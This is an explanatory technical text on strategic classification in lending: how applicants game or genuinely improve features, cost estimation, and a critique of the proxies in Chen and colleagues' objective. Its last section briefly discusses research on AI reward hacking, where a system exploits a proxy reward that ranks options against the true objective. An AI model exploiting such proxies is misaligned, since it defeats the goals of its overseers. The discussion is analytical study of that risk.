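For a neural network or other non-linear classifier, the lowest-cost direction towards acceptance varies from person to person and usually has no formula. One common approximation replaces the yes-or-no decision with the underlying score h, and has each simulated agent maximise h(z) − c(x, z) over possible new features z. This can be badly inaccurate, because with a linear score and a squared-distance cost, for example, it predicts that everyone moves by the same amount, however far they are from the threshold.

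Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, keep closer to the agent's real problem, which is to find the cheapest z that gets her accepted at a cost below 2. They combine the cost and the two conditions into one expression, called a Lagrangian:

L = c(x, z) + μ₁(γ − h(z)) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2)

Here γ is a small positive margin, and μ₁ and μ₂ are penalties for breaking the conditions. The computer then searches as follows:

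1. Adjust z slightly to reduce L.
2. Raise μ₁ if the classifier still rejects z, and raise μ₂ if z costs more than 2. Lower each penalty when its condition holds with room to spare, but never below zero.
3. Repeat until z settles.
4. Check both conditions. If either fails, assume that the agent keeps her original features.

The search may settle on a change that takes less effort than similar changes but not the least effort overall, so it can miss people who could have gained acceptance. But the final check ensures that everyone it counts could gain acceptance, so if two methods pass this check, the one that finds more people is closer to the true number. Geary and colleagues compared their method with the common approximation on nine datasets, and theirs found more people for all nine linear models and for eight of the nine neural networks. On one credit dataset, it found that 21% of people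 could change a neural network's decision, while the approximation found 5%.

They also used the method in training, taking into account how each adjustment to the network would change people's responses. The resulting networks had the highest or joint-highest accuracy after adaptation on seven of the nine datasets. These tests used small networks and simulated agents, and kept everyone's label fixed, so all adaptation counted as gaming. A designer interested in improvement could run the search separately for improvable and manipulable features, holding the other features constant each time.

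A more flexible classifier does not always give the designer more control. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that neural networks, which can ordinarily approximate almost any decision pattern, lose this ability once people change their features in response. For example, a small pocket of rejection inside an accepted region has no effect if everyone in it is able and willing to change their features enough to leave it.

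### How precisely people respond

All these methods assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. If they did, everyone within reach of the threshold would move exactly onto it, leaving an empty band of scores just below. Under the first rule in the table, nobody would end up with a score between −3.12 and 0.

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) looked for this pattern in earlier studies and mostly did not find it. American credit scores from 2003 showed no gap below 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers were raising the marks of students who had just missed it. The jump disappeared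 after a reform largely ended the practice. The teachers knew the cutoff and had full control over the marks, which is what the standard model assumes about everyone.

The credit data are weaker evidence than the exam data, since lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information. But the Kenyan phone experiment supports the same conclusion. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that participants who saw the decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who did not see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

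Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model, in which each agent best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose the lender uses the table's rule with weights (0.95, 0.3), and an applicant knows that she is 1.5 short but believes the lender uses the other rule, with weights (0.8, 0.6). She adds $490 and 1.84 profile points at a cost of 0.96, but this raises her true score by only 1.02, so she still gets no loan. If the lender uses (0.8, 0.6) and she believes (0.95, 0.3), she overshoots by 0.34. Her changes then cost more than necessary, but she also saves more than twice as much as she needed to.

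Assuming that people respond perfectly can lead a designer to set too high a threshold. For rules with a single feature and fixed labels, Jagadeesan and colleagues compared the standard model, which makes this assumption, with a broad class of alternatives in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth and a lower threshold never makes anyone's outcome worse. Under mild conditions, the standard model leads to the highest threshold in the class, and therefore to the greatest average burden on qualified people who need to reach it.

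People's errors may also follow a pattern. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on preparing a college application. Participants saw a bar chart of the true weights an AI system gave to features such as an interview and a résumé, then divided ten hours among the features. The first four hours spent on a feature raised the score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each and any further hours by 1 each.

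| Features | Weights | Participants who found a best allocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of unequal weights, because many allocations were equally good when the weights were similar. With two features of similar weight, any split that gave neither more than six hours counted as correct. But the errors with unequal weights were large. Participants gave the most important feature 2.1 hours too few when there were two features, and 4.1 too few when there were four. In the four-feature version, 18 of 24 people spent time on a LinkedIn profile, although the best plan was to spend none. Some participants also favoured the feature with the lowest starting score, even when another had the same weight.

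The task was hypothetical, and people applying for a real loan might take more care. But if they make similar mistakes, a rule that weights savings heavily will produce less saving and more profile polishing than the formula predicts. Ebrahimi and colleagues also show that such errors can help the designer if they mostly keep unqualified people below the threshold, or harm the designer if they mostly keep out qualified ones.

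Other researchers are building psychological findings into the response model. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) trains classifiers using prospect theory, which describes how people depart from strict rationality when they weigh gains, losses and risks.

### Estimating costs from data

Even a good model of behaviour needs realistic estimates of what it costs people to change. Björkegren and colleagues estimated these costs in Kenya by paying randomly chosen participants to change particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week. They assumed that costs grow with the square of the change. In the simplest case, where changing a behaviour by an amount a costs ½ka², a person paid p per unit of change will change the behaviour by p/k. The researcher knows p and observes the change, and can therefore solve for k.

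The results were plausible. Participants found it easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much call lengths varied. A lender could run a similar trial by offering small bonuses for saving or updating a profile, but it would have to check whether people respond to a bonus as they would to the prospect of a loan.

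A lender that has already deployed a rule may be able to infer costs from what happened next. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, explain why it cannot do so without further assumptions. Each rule reveals only one destination for each kind of person, and a few destinations are not enough to work out the cost of every possible change. They therefore consider only costs that derive from a single convex function φ:

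c(z, z′) = φ(z′) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z)·(z′ − z)

Squared distance is one such cost. An agent with this kind of cost stops changing her features when one more step would add as much cost as benefit. This condition links her old features to her new ones, so it can be used to predict how the population's features will shift for any given φ. The method searches for the φ that best explains how the data changed after deployment, without needing to track individuals. Because it relies on benefits that change gradually, it suits decisions such as the size of a loan better than yes-or-no decisions.

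Bracale and colleagues also show how much prediction error can grow when a designer misjudges how hard features are to change. In a one-feature version of their example, the designer predicts a numerical outcome, the feature's true weight is 1, and adaptation changes the feature but not the outcome. If the feature is as hard to change as the designer assumes, the best weight is 0.59, which gives an expected squared error of 0.29 beyond unavoidable noise. If the feature is ten times as easy to change as assumed, the same weight gives an error of 12.3. Ignoring the feature and making the same prediction for everyone would give an error of 1.

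### Rules that are only partly disclosed

A designer can also influence people's responses by choosing how much to tell them. In Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the designer publishes a set of possible rules and promises to use one of them. People are cautious, so they change their features only if satisfying every rule in the set is worth it to them.

Suppose the lender announces that it will use one of the two rules in the table, and has privately chosen weights (0.8, 0.6). An applicant who scores −1.5 under both rules would have saved $490 if she had known the choice. To be sure of acceptance, she now saves $1,050, because the cheapest way to pass the savings-heavy rule also passes the other. An applicant who scores −3 under both gives up, although meeting the chosen rule alone would have been worthwhile for her. A third applicant, who already passes the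 chosen rule but scores −1.5 under the other, makes a change she doesn't need.

Hikri and Rosenfeld show that a well-chosen set of linear rules can sometimes make decisions more accurate than any single linear rule could, even if nobody adapted to that single rule. Their analysis keeps labels fixed and depends on people being cautious. Applicants who are willing to gamble might prepare only for the rule they think more likely. Hikri and Rosenfeld also assume that a regulator limits the set, because a designer could otherwise publish a rule together with its exact opposite. Nobody can satisfy both, so cautious applicants would change nothing. That would prevent gaming, but the lender would also lose the extra saving.

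## An objective that combines a penalty for error with a reward for improvement

Once the lender can predict how applicants would respond to any rule, it would ideally choose the rule that minimises improvement-aware error. Chen (2024), in *Learning and Socially Responsible Decision-Making with Strategic Feedback*, starts from this objective but replaces it because the labels after adaptation are unknown during training. The substitute that Chen and colleagues designed, the constructive adaptation risk, needs only the old labels, the sorted features and the costs of changing them.

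For each applicant, the lender works out two hypothetical responses. In one she changes only manipulable features and ends up with features xᴹ. In the other she changes only improvable features and ends up with xᴵ. The risk is

R(w) = Pr[f(xᴹ) ≠ y] + λ · Pr[f(xᴵ) = −1]

The first term is the error rate if everyone only manipulated, measured against the old labels because manipulation does not change the outcome. The second term is the share of people who could not gain acceptance through improvement alone, weighted by a positive number λ. Chen and colleagues consider pure manipulation the worst response and pure improvement the best, with real applicants somewhere in between. They also link these terms to strategic error and true qualification in two propositions.

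The latest version of Chen and colleagues' preprint, from June 2021, defines the second term in two conflicting ways. Equation 1 uses the share of people whom the rule accepts after they improve, so a designer who minimised it would be trying to keep improvers out. Equation 6 uses the share whom the rule still rejects, as above. Only equation 6 fits the rest of the paper, where a very large λ leads the designer to accept everyone, since under equation 1 the designer would reject everyone. Chen, Wang and Liu (2023) published the method in a journal as *Learning to Incentivize Improvements from Strategic Agents*, and the dissertation chapter of the same title defines the second term as equation 6 does.

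### Two threshold tests

The strategic shifts for pure manipulation and pure improvement make both terms easy to compute. They are 2√Ω_M and 2√Ω_I, where Ω_M and Ω_I are the manipulable and improvable parts of Ω. The lender can apply two tests to an applicant's original score:

- The rule accepts her after pure manipulation if w·x ≥ −2√Ω_M.
- The rule accepts her after pure improvement if w·x ≥ −2√Ω_I.

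With weights of 0.95 on savings and 0.3 on the profile, and the costs from the previous section, the two thresholds are −1.34 and −1.90. Here are five applicants under that rule:

| Original score | Would repay now? | Accepted after polishing her profile | Accepted after saving | Adds to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| −1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| −1.2 | No | Yes, a mistake | Yes | 1 |
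| −1.6 | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| −2.5 | No | No | No | λ |

Dividing the total by five gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.2λ. The applicant at −1.0 would repay, but the rule rejects her unless she adapts. She counts as correctly classified in the first term only because she could get accepted by polishing her application.

### Earning credit by lowering the bar

Suppose the lender adds 0.7 to every score and keeps the weights on savings and profiles the same. The applicant at −2.5 moves to −1.8, so she can now qualify by saving, and the second term falls to zero. The applicant at −1.6 moves to −0.9, so she can now qualify by polishing her profile, and the classifier makes a second mistake. The risk becomes 0.4, compared with 0.2 + 0.2λ before the change, so a designer prefers to add the 0.7 if λ is above 1.

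The lender has only moved the threshold closer to the applicant's score, which doesn't make it any easier for her to improve. Another $1,000 in savings still adds 0.95 to her score and costs her 1, and the largest gap she will close by saving is still 1.90.

Subtracting 0.2 from every score instead would leave the applicant who scored −1.2 just short of acceptance even after manipulation, which removes the one mistake. The table compares the three rules, and its last column uses the full response, in which people change both features.

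| Change to every score | Error after pure manipulation | Share who cannot qualify by saving | Risk | Total extra savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2λ | $3,090 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2λ | $2,670 |
| +0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | $2,460 |

The strictest rule is better than the original for any λ, and the lower bar is better than the strictest rule only if λ is above 2. The lower bar produces the least saving. With it, the applicant who started at −2.5 saves $1,260 when she would otherwise have given up, but the next three applicants have smaller gaps to close and save less than before. The second term counts the people who could qualify by improving, regardless of how much they improve.

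The lender could also bring the last applicant within reach of the bar by giving savings more weight. Suppose it measures savings from the average, so that changing the weight doesn't affect the score of someone with average savings. If the applicant at −2.5 has average savings and the lender raises the weight on savings from 0.95 to 1.25, she can close a gap of 2.5 by saving alone. She would respond by saving $1,550, which is more than she would save under the lower bar. But the higher weight lowers the scores of people with below-average savings, so the lender has to recompute both terms for everyone.

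### From counting people to a smooth loss

A computer cannot easily minimise the risk in this form. A small change to the weights usually moves nobody across either threshold, so the counts stay the same and do not show which way to adjust them.

To get around this, Chen and colleagues first rewrite the risk. Decisions and labels are both −1 or +1, so (1 − f·y)/2 is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. With E for the average over applicants, the risk is therefore

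R(w) = ½(1 + λ) − ½ E[f(xᴹ)·y] − ½λ E[f(xᴵ)]

The first part is constant. What remains is to make decisions after manipulation agree with the labels, and to make decisions after improvement positive. They then replace each yes-or-no decision with its margin, the amount by which the applicant passes or misses the test, and apply the logistic loss ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for a margin of zero and 2.13 for a margin of −2. The quantity to minimise is the average over applicants of

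ℓ(y·(w·x + 2√Ω_M)) + λ·ℓ(w·x + 2√Ω_I)

The logistic loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. In ordinary logistic regression this guarantees that any minimum the computer finds is the best one. The guarantee fails here because the weights also appear inside the square roots. Each shift is itself a convex function of the weights, and what happens next depends on the sign in front of it:

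- For an unqualified applicant, the first loss rises as the shift grows. It is an increasing convex function of a convex function, so it stays convex.
- For a qualified applicant, the first loss falls as the shift grows, and it may not be convex.
- The second loss falls as the shift grows for every applicant, so it may not be convex either.

The second loss is not convex, as a case with one feature shows. Savings are again measured from the average, so an applicant with average savings has a value of 0, and the rule's threshold is also 0. A savings weight of 1 gives her a shift of 2 and a second loss of 0.13, and a weight of −1 gives the same loss. A weight of 0, halfway between them, gives a loss of 0.69, but a convex function is never higher at the midpoint than the average of its two ends. Training may therefore stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

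### How training moves the weights

At each step, the computer changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. For one applicant, let p be a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the worse she does on the first test, given her label, and let q be the same for the second test:

p = 1/(1 + exp(y·(w·x + 2√Ω_M))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(w·x + 2√Ω_I))

With one feature of each type, both with positive weights, she pushes the weights by these amounts:

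| Weight | Push from the error term | Push from the improvement term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | p·y·savings | λ·q·(savings + 2) |
| Profile | p·y·(profile + 4.47) | λ·q·profile |
| Constant | p·y | λ·q |

Without the 2 and the 4.47, the first column would have the same form as in ordinary logistic regression. The 2 appears because one more unit of weight on savings lets people close a gap 2 points larger by saving. Through the improvement term, every applicant therefore raises the savings weight a little, and those furthest from qualifying raise it most. The 4.47, which is 2√5, is the corresponding figure for the profile. Its sign depends on the label, because a larger profile weight would help applicants get in by polishing. Unqualified applicants therefore lower that weight, and qualified applicants raise it.

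For the five applicants, these extra pushes average +0.71λ on the savings weight and −0.59 on the profile weight. The remaining pushes on those two weights depend on each person's savings and profile, but the push on the constant does not. It averages −0.13 + 0.36λ, so training starts to lower the bar once λ exceeds about 0.37, while also moving weight from the profile to savings.

With several improvable features, the extra push on them is 2S_I w_I/√Ω_I, where S_I and w_I are the parts of S and w for those features. If changing one feature doesn't make another easier or harder to change, the biggest push goes to a feature that is easy to change and already has a large weight, and a feature with zero weight gets no push. A rule that starts with zero weight on taking a budgeting course may therefore keep it at zero, even if the course would be an easy way for people to improve.

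### Choosing λ

In the original risk, λ is the number of extra mistakes the designer would accept to bring one more person within reach of qualifying by improvement. At λ = 0.5, the designer would accept one extra mistake for every two people. A lender could estimate λ from dollar amounts. If an average mistake costs $2,000 and enabling one more applicant to qualify by saving is worth $500 to the lender, λ is 0.25. The $2,000 has to be an average over defaults and wrongly rejected borrowers because the first term counts them as equally bad.

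As λ approaches zero, only the error after pure manipulation matters, so the designer discourages manipulation but has no reason to encourage improvement. Chen and colleagues write that an infinite λ yields a trivial classifier that accepts everyone. For a fixed group of people, however, the original risk does not require accepting everyone. Adding 0.6 to the five scores is enough to bring the last applicant to −1.90, where saving is just worthwhile for her. After that, raising λ has no further effect. If scores had no lower limit, some people would always score too low for improvement to be worthwhile, and only a rule that accepted everyone would bring the second term to zero.

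The exchange rate becomes less exact with the logistic loss. For the five applicants, the smooth version of the objective is 0.46 + 0.48λ under the original rule and 0.60 + 0.28λ with 0.7 added to each score. The lower bar therefore gives the smaller value when λ is above about 0.70, whereas the threshold was 1 when using counts. One reason is that the logistic loss keeps falling as a score rises, even for someone who has already passed the test. The logistic losses also change if every weight, including the constant, is multiplied by ten, although nobody's decision changes before or after adaptation because gaps and shifts grow by the same factor.

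It is therefore safer to train with several values of λ and, for each result, count the errors and the people able to qualify by improving. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 10 and found that error and the share of people able to qualify this way generally rose together. A lender could set the highest error it can tolerate and, within that limit, choose the rule that lets the most people qualify by improving.

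It should also check whether accepting more error brought any benefit. One way is to take the rule trained with the smallest λ and lower its threshold until it puts the same share of people within reach as the rule trained with a large λ. If the adjusted rule makes no more mistakes than the other, the large λ achieved nothing that lowering the threshold would not have.

### Discouraging impossible changes

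The previous section described the penalty that Chen and colleagues add when the response formula predicts a change people cannot make, such as losing a qualification. Call its constant κ, to keep it apart from the qualification function η. For each applicant, the designer adds

κ · Σⱼ max(dⱼ·(Δ(x) − x)ⱼ, 0)

where dⱼ is +1 if feature j must not rise, −1 if it must not fall and 0 if it can do either. The penalty uses Δ(x), the full response, because that is what the formula predicts people will actually do.

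The preprint has two sign errors that matter to anyone writing the code. It subtracts the penalty from an objective that the designer minimises, which would reward forbidden changes. In the credit card payment example, it lists education with a direction of +1, which by the paper's definition forbids people from gaining education. The reported result, in which a predicted drop in education disappears, fits a direction of −1.

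If costs do not interact, the formula predicts that people will lower a feature only when its weight is negative, so the penalty mainly keeps the weight on education from going below zero. If costs do interact, people may make a forbidden change even when every weight is positive. In the earlier example of savings competing with a budgeting course, an applicant with a gap of 1 would cut her savings by $385. If the lender forbids such cuts and sets κ to 100, her cut adds 38.5 to the objective. One person can add at most 1 + λ to the counts, so a κ this large comes close to a ban.

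The lender has another reason to forbid cuts in savings, even though people can make them. The shift 2√Ω_I is the same whether the savings weight is −0.95 or 0.95, so a rule that marked people down for saving would get as much credit for its shift as one that rewarded saving, on the assumption that people could qualify by spending their savings. Past data will usually keep the weight positive if savers repay more often, but the second term does not ensure this.

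The penalty also misses applicants who are too far from the threshold to adapt, because their predicted change is zero and so is their penalty. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by putting the threshold out of applicants' reach, and the designer should check whether this has happened.

### The training procedure

1. Collect records of people's features before they adapted to the rule, along with their outcomes. Sort the features into improvable, manipulable and immutable. Chen and colleagues put features with unknown effects in the manipulable group.
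2. Set the cost matrix S⁻¹, in units that make acceptance worth 2, and check that every possible change has a cost above zero.
3. Fit an ordinary logistic regression and use its weights as the starting point. Give any improvable feature with a weight of zero a small positive one.
4. Choose λ, κ and the forbidden directions.
5. Compute √Ω_M and √Ω_I from the current weights. Then compute each applicant's two losses and her penalty, and average the total over all applicants.
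6. Adjust the weights to reduce this average, and repeat step 5 until it stops falling. Chen and colleagues used BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients. Training took a few minutes on a six-core desktop processor.
7. Start again from several other sets of weights and keep the result with the lowest average.
8. On records held back from training, count the mistakes after pure manipulation and the people who could not qualify by improving. Repeat from step 4 with other values of λ, then choose among the resulting rules.

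The check in step 2 is easy to overlook, and the cost matrix printed in Chen's dissertation fails it. In that matrix, changing either a checking balance or a savings balance by one unit costs 1, and the entry linking the two is −1. Raising both by one unit would then cost √(1 + 1 − 2) = 0, so if a rule rewarded both balances, everyone could reach any threshold at no cost.

The dissertation also allows the costs of improvable and manipulable features to interact, which the preprint does not. To find the shift for pure improvement, the designer now inverts only the improvable features' block of the cost matrix S⁻¹. Suppose the costs are 1 for savings and 0.2 for the profile, with a linking entry of −0.2 because saving makes a profile easier to improve. Inverting the savings block gives the correct shift of 1.90. Inverting the whole matrix and then taking the savings entry gives 2.12, which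 is too large because someone who only saves gets no benefit from the link.

These interactions then affect neither term, because neither hypothetical response changes both kinds of feature. In the earlier example of steady work and profiles, the designer would therefore get no credit in the second term for the extra work that a profile-only rule can encourage.

For non-linear classifiers, Chen proposes using the explanation method LIME to approximate the model around each applicant. The designer samples points near the applicant and fits a linear classifier to the model's decisions on them. Putting this classifier's weights into the response formulas gives the applicant's xᴹ and xᴵ, which the designer uses in the objective and updates as training changes the model. Chen does not extend the theoretical guarantees to this version. The linear classifier describes the model only near the applicant's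 current features, so its predictions are likely to be least reliable for people who would have to change a lot to be accepted.

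## Whether the objective's two proxies track true qualification

The constructive adaptation risk uses two proxies, which the lender can compute from old records, for quantities it cannot observe. The error proxy, the error rate if everyone only manipulated, replaces the error rate after people respond as they really would. The improvement proxy, the share of people the rule would accept if everyone only improved, replaces the share who would become qualified. Chen and colleagues support each substitution with a proposition, but both proofs assume most of what they are meant to show.

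### Proposition 5 and its assumption

Proposition 5 concerns people whose true label stays the same after their full response, in which they may change both their savings and their profile. It states that the rule's error rate on these people is no higher than the error proxy:

Pr[f(Δ(x)) ≠ y | label unchanged] ≤ Pr[f(xᴹ) ≠ y]

The proof has three steps:

1. Divide people according to whether pure manipulation changes their label. The error proxy is a weighted average of the error rates in the two groups.
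2. Manipulation never changes a label, by definition. One group is therefore empty, and the error proxy equals the error rate in the other.
3. Assume that this error rate is at least as high as the one on the left of the inequality.

Step 3 assumes the proposition that Chen and colleagues want to prove. They write the assumption with an extra condition on its right-hand side, that manipulation leaves the label unchanged. This is true of everyone, so the condition can be removed, which leaves the proposition's inequality.

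They also describe the assumption in words, as the claim that manipulation is more likely than the full response to lead to acceptance when labels do not change. This is a different claim, because acceptance is a mistake only if the person is unqualified. It is also hard to satisfy, because anyone who can get accepted by polishing her profile can do the same under the full response, where nothing forces her to save. The claim can hold only because the full-response side leaves out anyone whose label changed, so the two sides average over different people.

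### A default that the objective misses

Suppose the rule weights savings at 0.95 and the profile at 0.3, and an unqualified applicant scores −1.5. Manipulation alone can raise her score by at most 1.34, so the error proxy counts her as correctly rejected. Her full response can raise it by up to 2.33, and she gets the loan by saving another $1,050 and adding 1.66 points to her profile.

Suppose she started with $6,500 and needs $8,000 to be able to repay. She now has $7,550, so she defaults. If all applicants were like her, the error proxy would be 0 and the true error rate would be 1.

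The improvement proxy is also wrong about her. If saving were her only option, she would close the gap by saving $1,580, which would take her past $8,000. Under the objective, the rule therefore gets full credit for letting her qualify by improving, and her contribution to the constructive adaptation risk is zero, the lowest possible. But she will not save while polishing her profile is easier.

Under this rule, the error proxy and the error after the full response differ only for people whose original scores lie between −2.33 and −1.34. The error proxy counts the qualified people in that band as mistakes, because manipulation alone would not get them accepted. After the full response, everyone in the band is accepted, so the unqualified people are the mistakes. So if nobody's label changes, Proposition 5 holds exactly when the band contains at least as many qualified people as unqualified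 ones.

Training makes that unlikely. If the chance of being qualified rises with the score, the threshold that minimises the error proxy puts the top of the band at the score where half of people are qualified, so most people in the band are unqualified. The band also widens as the rule relies more on savings, from about 0.4 points under weights of (0.8, 0.6) to about 1 point under (0.95, 0.3). The error proxy therefore becomes less reliable for the kind of rule the objective is supposed to find.

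A better check is the ordinary strategic error, which the lender can compute from the same records. If adapting never makes a qualified person unqualified, the improvement-aware error cannot exceed the strategic error, because people the rule still rejects have not adapted and those it accepts are at least as qualified as before. Training to minimise strategic error would bring back the overly strict rules described earlier, but computing it after training takes almost no computation.

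The condition matters, though. Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated adaptation using data on 7,076 social network users, some of them spammers. They altered one causal feature so that increasing it helped within the range of the original data but hurt beyond it. A classifier trained to assume that labels stay fixed appeared to be 91.2% accurate after adaptation, but its real accuracy was 84.0% because 7.2% of people had gone from a positive label to a negative one. Something similar could happen to a lender if applicants built up their savings by dropping their insurance.

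### Proposition 6 and covariate shift

Proposition 6, which is about the improvement proxy, relies on covariate shift, under which the old repayment rate for each set of features still holds after people adapt. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, call this a natural assumption for strategic responses, and contrast it with the older assumption that labels never change. In their example, an applicant sees that a rule penalises debt more than it rewards savings, so she uses her $20,000 of savings to halve a $40,000 debt. Covariate shift implies that she is now exactly as likely to repay as people in the old records who owed $20,000 and had never saved anything. That could be wrong, since she has shown that she can save.

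The proposition uses a density ratio, ω(x), which is the share of people with features x after adaptation divided by the share before. It also assumes that being qualified and being accepted are each positively correlated with ω. Its conclusion is that acceptance rises if and only if qualification rises.

The argument is short. Under covariate shift, the share of qualified people after adaptation is the old population's average of ω × 1[y = +1], where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the old share gives the average of (ω − 1) × 1[y = +1]. Since ω averages 1, this is the covariance of ω with being qualified. The same steps work for acceptance, so

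rise in qualification = Cov(ω, qualified)

rise in acceptance = Cov(ω, accepted)

A positive correlation means a positive covariance, so assuming both correlations makes both sides of the equivalence true from the start, and the "if and only if" holds trivially. The assumption about acceptance is harmless because acceptance rises whenever anybody successfully adapts, but the assumption about qualification restates the conclusion.

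### Two lenders with the same records

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least $8,000 saved. Saving each extra $1,000 costs 1, so people with $7,000 will save the rest and people with $5,000 will not. There are 100 applicants:

| Savings | People before | People after | ω | Repayment rate in old records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 20% |
| $7,000 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
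| $8,000 | 30 | 60 | 2 | 80% |

Before adaptation, 30 people are accepted and 44 would repay. Afterwards, 60 are accepted.

If savings cause repayment and the old rates hold, 80% of the 60 people with $8,000 now repay, along with 8 of the 40 who stayed at $5,000, so the number who repay rises from 44 to 56. The covariance formula also gives a rise of 12 percentage points, with −0.12 from the people who left $7,000 and +0.24 from the doubling of the number of people at $8,000.

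Suppose a second lender has identical records, but its applicants save and repay because they have steady work, and saving itself has no effect on repayment. The 30 people who move up to $8,000 do not find steadier work, so 12 of them repay, as before. The number of people accepted still doubles, but the number who would repay stays at 44. The repayment rate among people with $8,000 falls from 80% to 60%.

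Both lenders would compute the same improvement proxy and find in their old records that ω is positively correlated with repayment. They differ only in whether covariate shift holds, which neither can test with records from before deployment.

Qualification could even fall while the proxies improve. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, a paper on misleading measures of treatment success, describes a similar case in medicine. Doctors used irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for cardiac death because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. A drug that reduced irregular heartbeats was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

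Even for the first lender, the result is about averages. Of the 30 people who moved, 12 would have repaid before and 24 do now. Perhaps 12 people became able to repay and nobody was harmed. The numbers are equally consistent with all 18 of the others becoming able to repay while 6 of the original 12 lost that ability. Horowitz and Rosenfeld construct a case in which every unqualified person adapts and gets accepted, but a cause they cannot change keeps half of them unqualified. Acceptance and qualification both rise, as Proposition 6 requires, but the rule is wrong about half of the people it newly accepts.

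### When movers gather on the boundary

In the example, ω can be calculated because savings come in whole thousands. In Chen and colleagues' model, features can vary continuously, and everyone who moves stops exactly at the threshold, where the score is zero. Practically nobody has that score before the rule is published, but many people do afterwards, so at those points ω is a positive number divided by zero.

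Leaving out the boundary does not help, because the ratio would then be 0 for people who moved away and 1 for everyone else, and would no longer average 1. Even if every mover became an excellent borrower, the formulas would give no rise in acceptance and, if any of the movers had been qualified, a fall in qualification. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the difficulty is not specific to one cost function. When responses are noisy, however, the ratio is usually finite.

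The lender can avoid the ratio by following people rather than sets of features. The rise in acceptance is the share of people who move. The rise in qualification is that share multiplied by the movers' average gain in the probability of repaying. For the first lender, this is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12, as before. Acceptance and qualification therefore rise together whenever movers gain on average. But to calculate that gain, the lender must estimate the qualification function, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

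### When the proxies are informative

The improvement proxy is a reasonable guide if the improvable features affect the outcome and the old repayment rates still hold for people who change those features. Repayment must also be more likely at people's new feature values than at their old ones. If people with $7,000 in savings already repaid as often as people with $8,000, saving the extra $1,000 would not make repayment more likely, even if the rates stayed the same.

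Covariate shift is much less plausible for the full response. It implies that someone who polishes her profile becomes as good a risk as people who always had a good one, whereas the error proxy assumes that polishing changes nobody's label. If the profile helps predict repayment among people with the same savings, the two assumptions cannot both hold for the same response. Proposition 6 therefore has to be restricted to pure improvement, and real applicants will respond that way only if manipulation is difficult or the rule rewards it little.

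The error proxy is exact if people only manipulate. It is also exact in Shrivastava and colleagues' model, where people change only one feature, if that feature is the profile. If people both manipulate and save, the proxy can still be a safe upper bound, as long as most of the people whom saving brings within reach of acceptance were already qualified or become qualified.

### Whether a proxy needs only to rank rules correctly

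A designer could accept all of this and still defend the objective, because training only has to choose among rules. A proxy that gets every error rate wrong does no harm if it ranks the rules correctly.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea for AI systems trained to maximise a reward. In the paper, a proxy is hackable if it ranks one option above another while the true objective ranks them the other way round. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

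Whether a proxy passes depends on which policies the system can choose from. If the robot had time for only one room, rewarding only the attic would be safe too. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy passes only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. But for any finite set of policies, at least one useful proxy passes. Their theorem does not cover classifiers, but it gives a lender some reason to trust its proxies more when comparing five trained rules than when searching over every possible set of weights.

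As a small test, the table compares the same three thresholds on the five applicants from the previous section, using old labels for both error rates.

| Change to every score | Error proxy | Error after the full response | Share who cannot qualify by saving | Total extra savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $3,090 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $2,670 |
| +0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | $2,460 |

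The error proxy is too low in every row, but it never reverses the order of two rules. The improvement proxy does reverse the order, because it gives the lowest bar the best score even though that bar leads to the least saving. If every extra $1,000 raises the chance of repaying by the same amount, the lowest bar also leads to the smallest gain in qualification.

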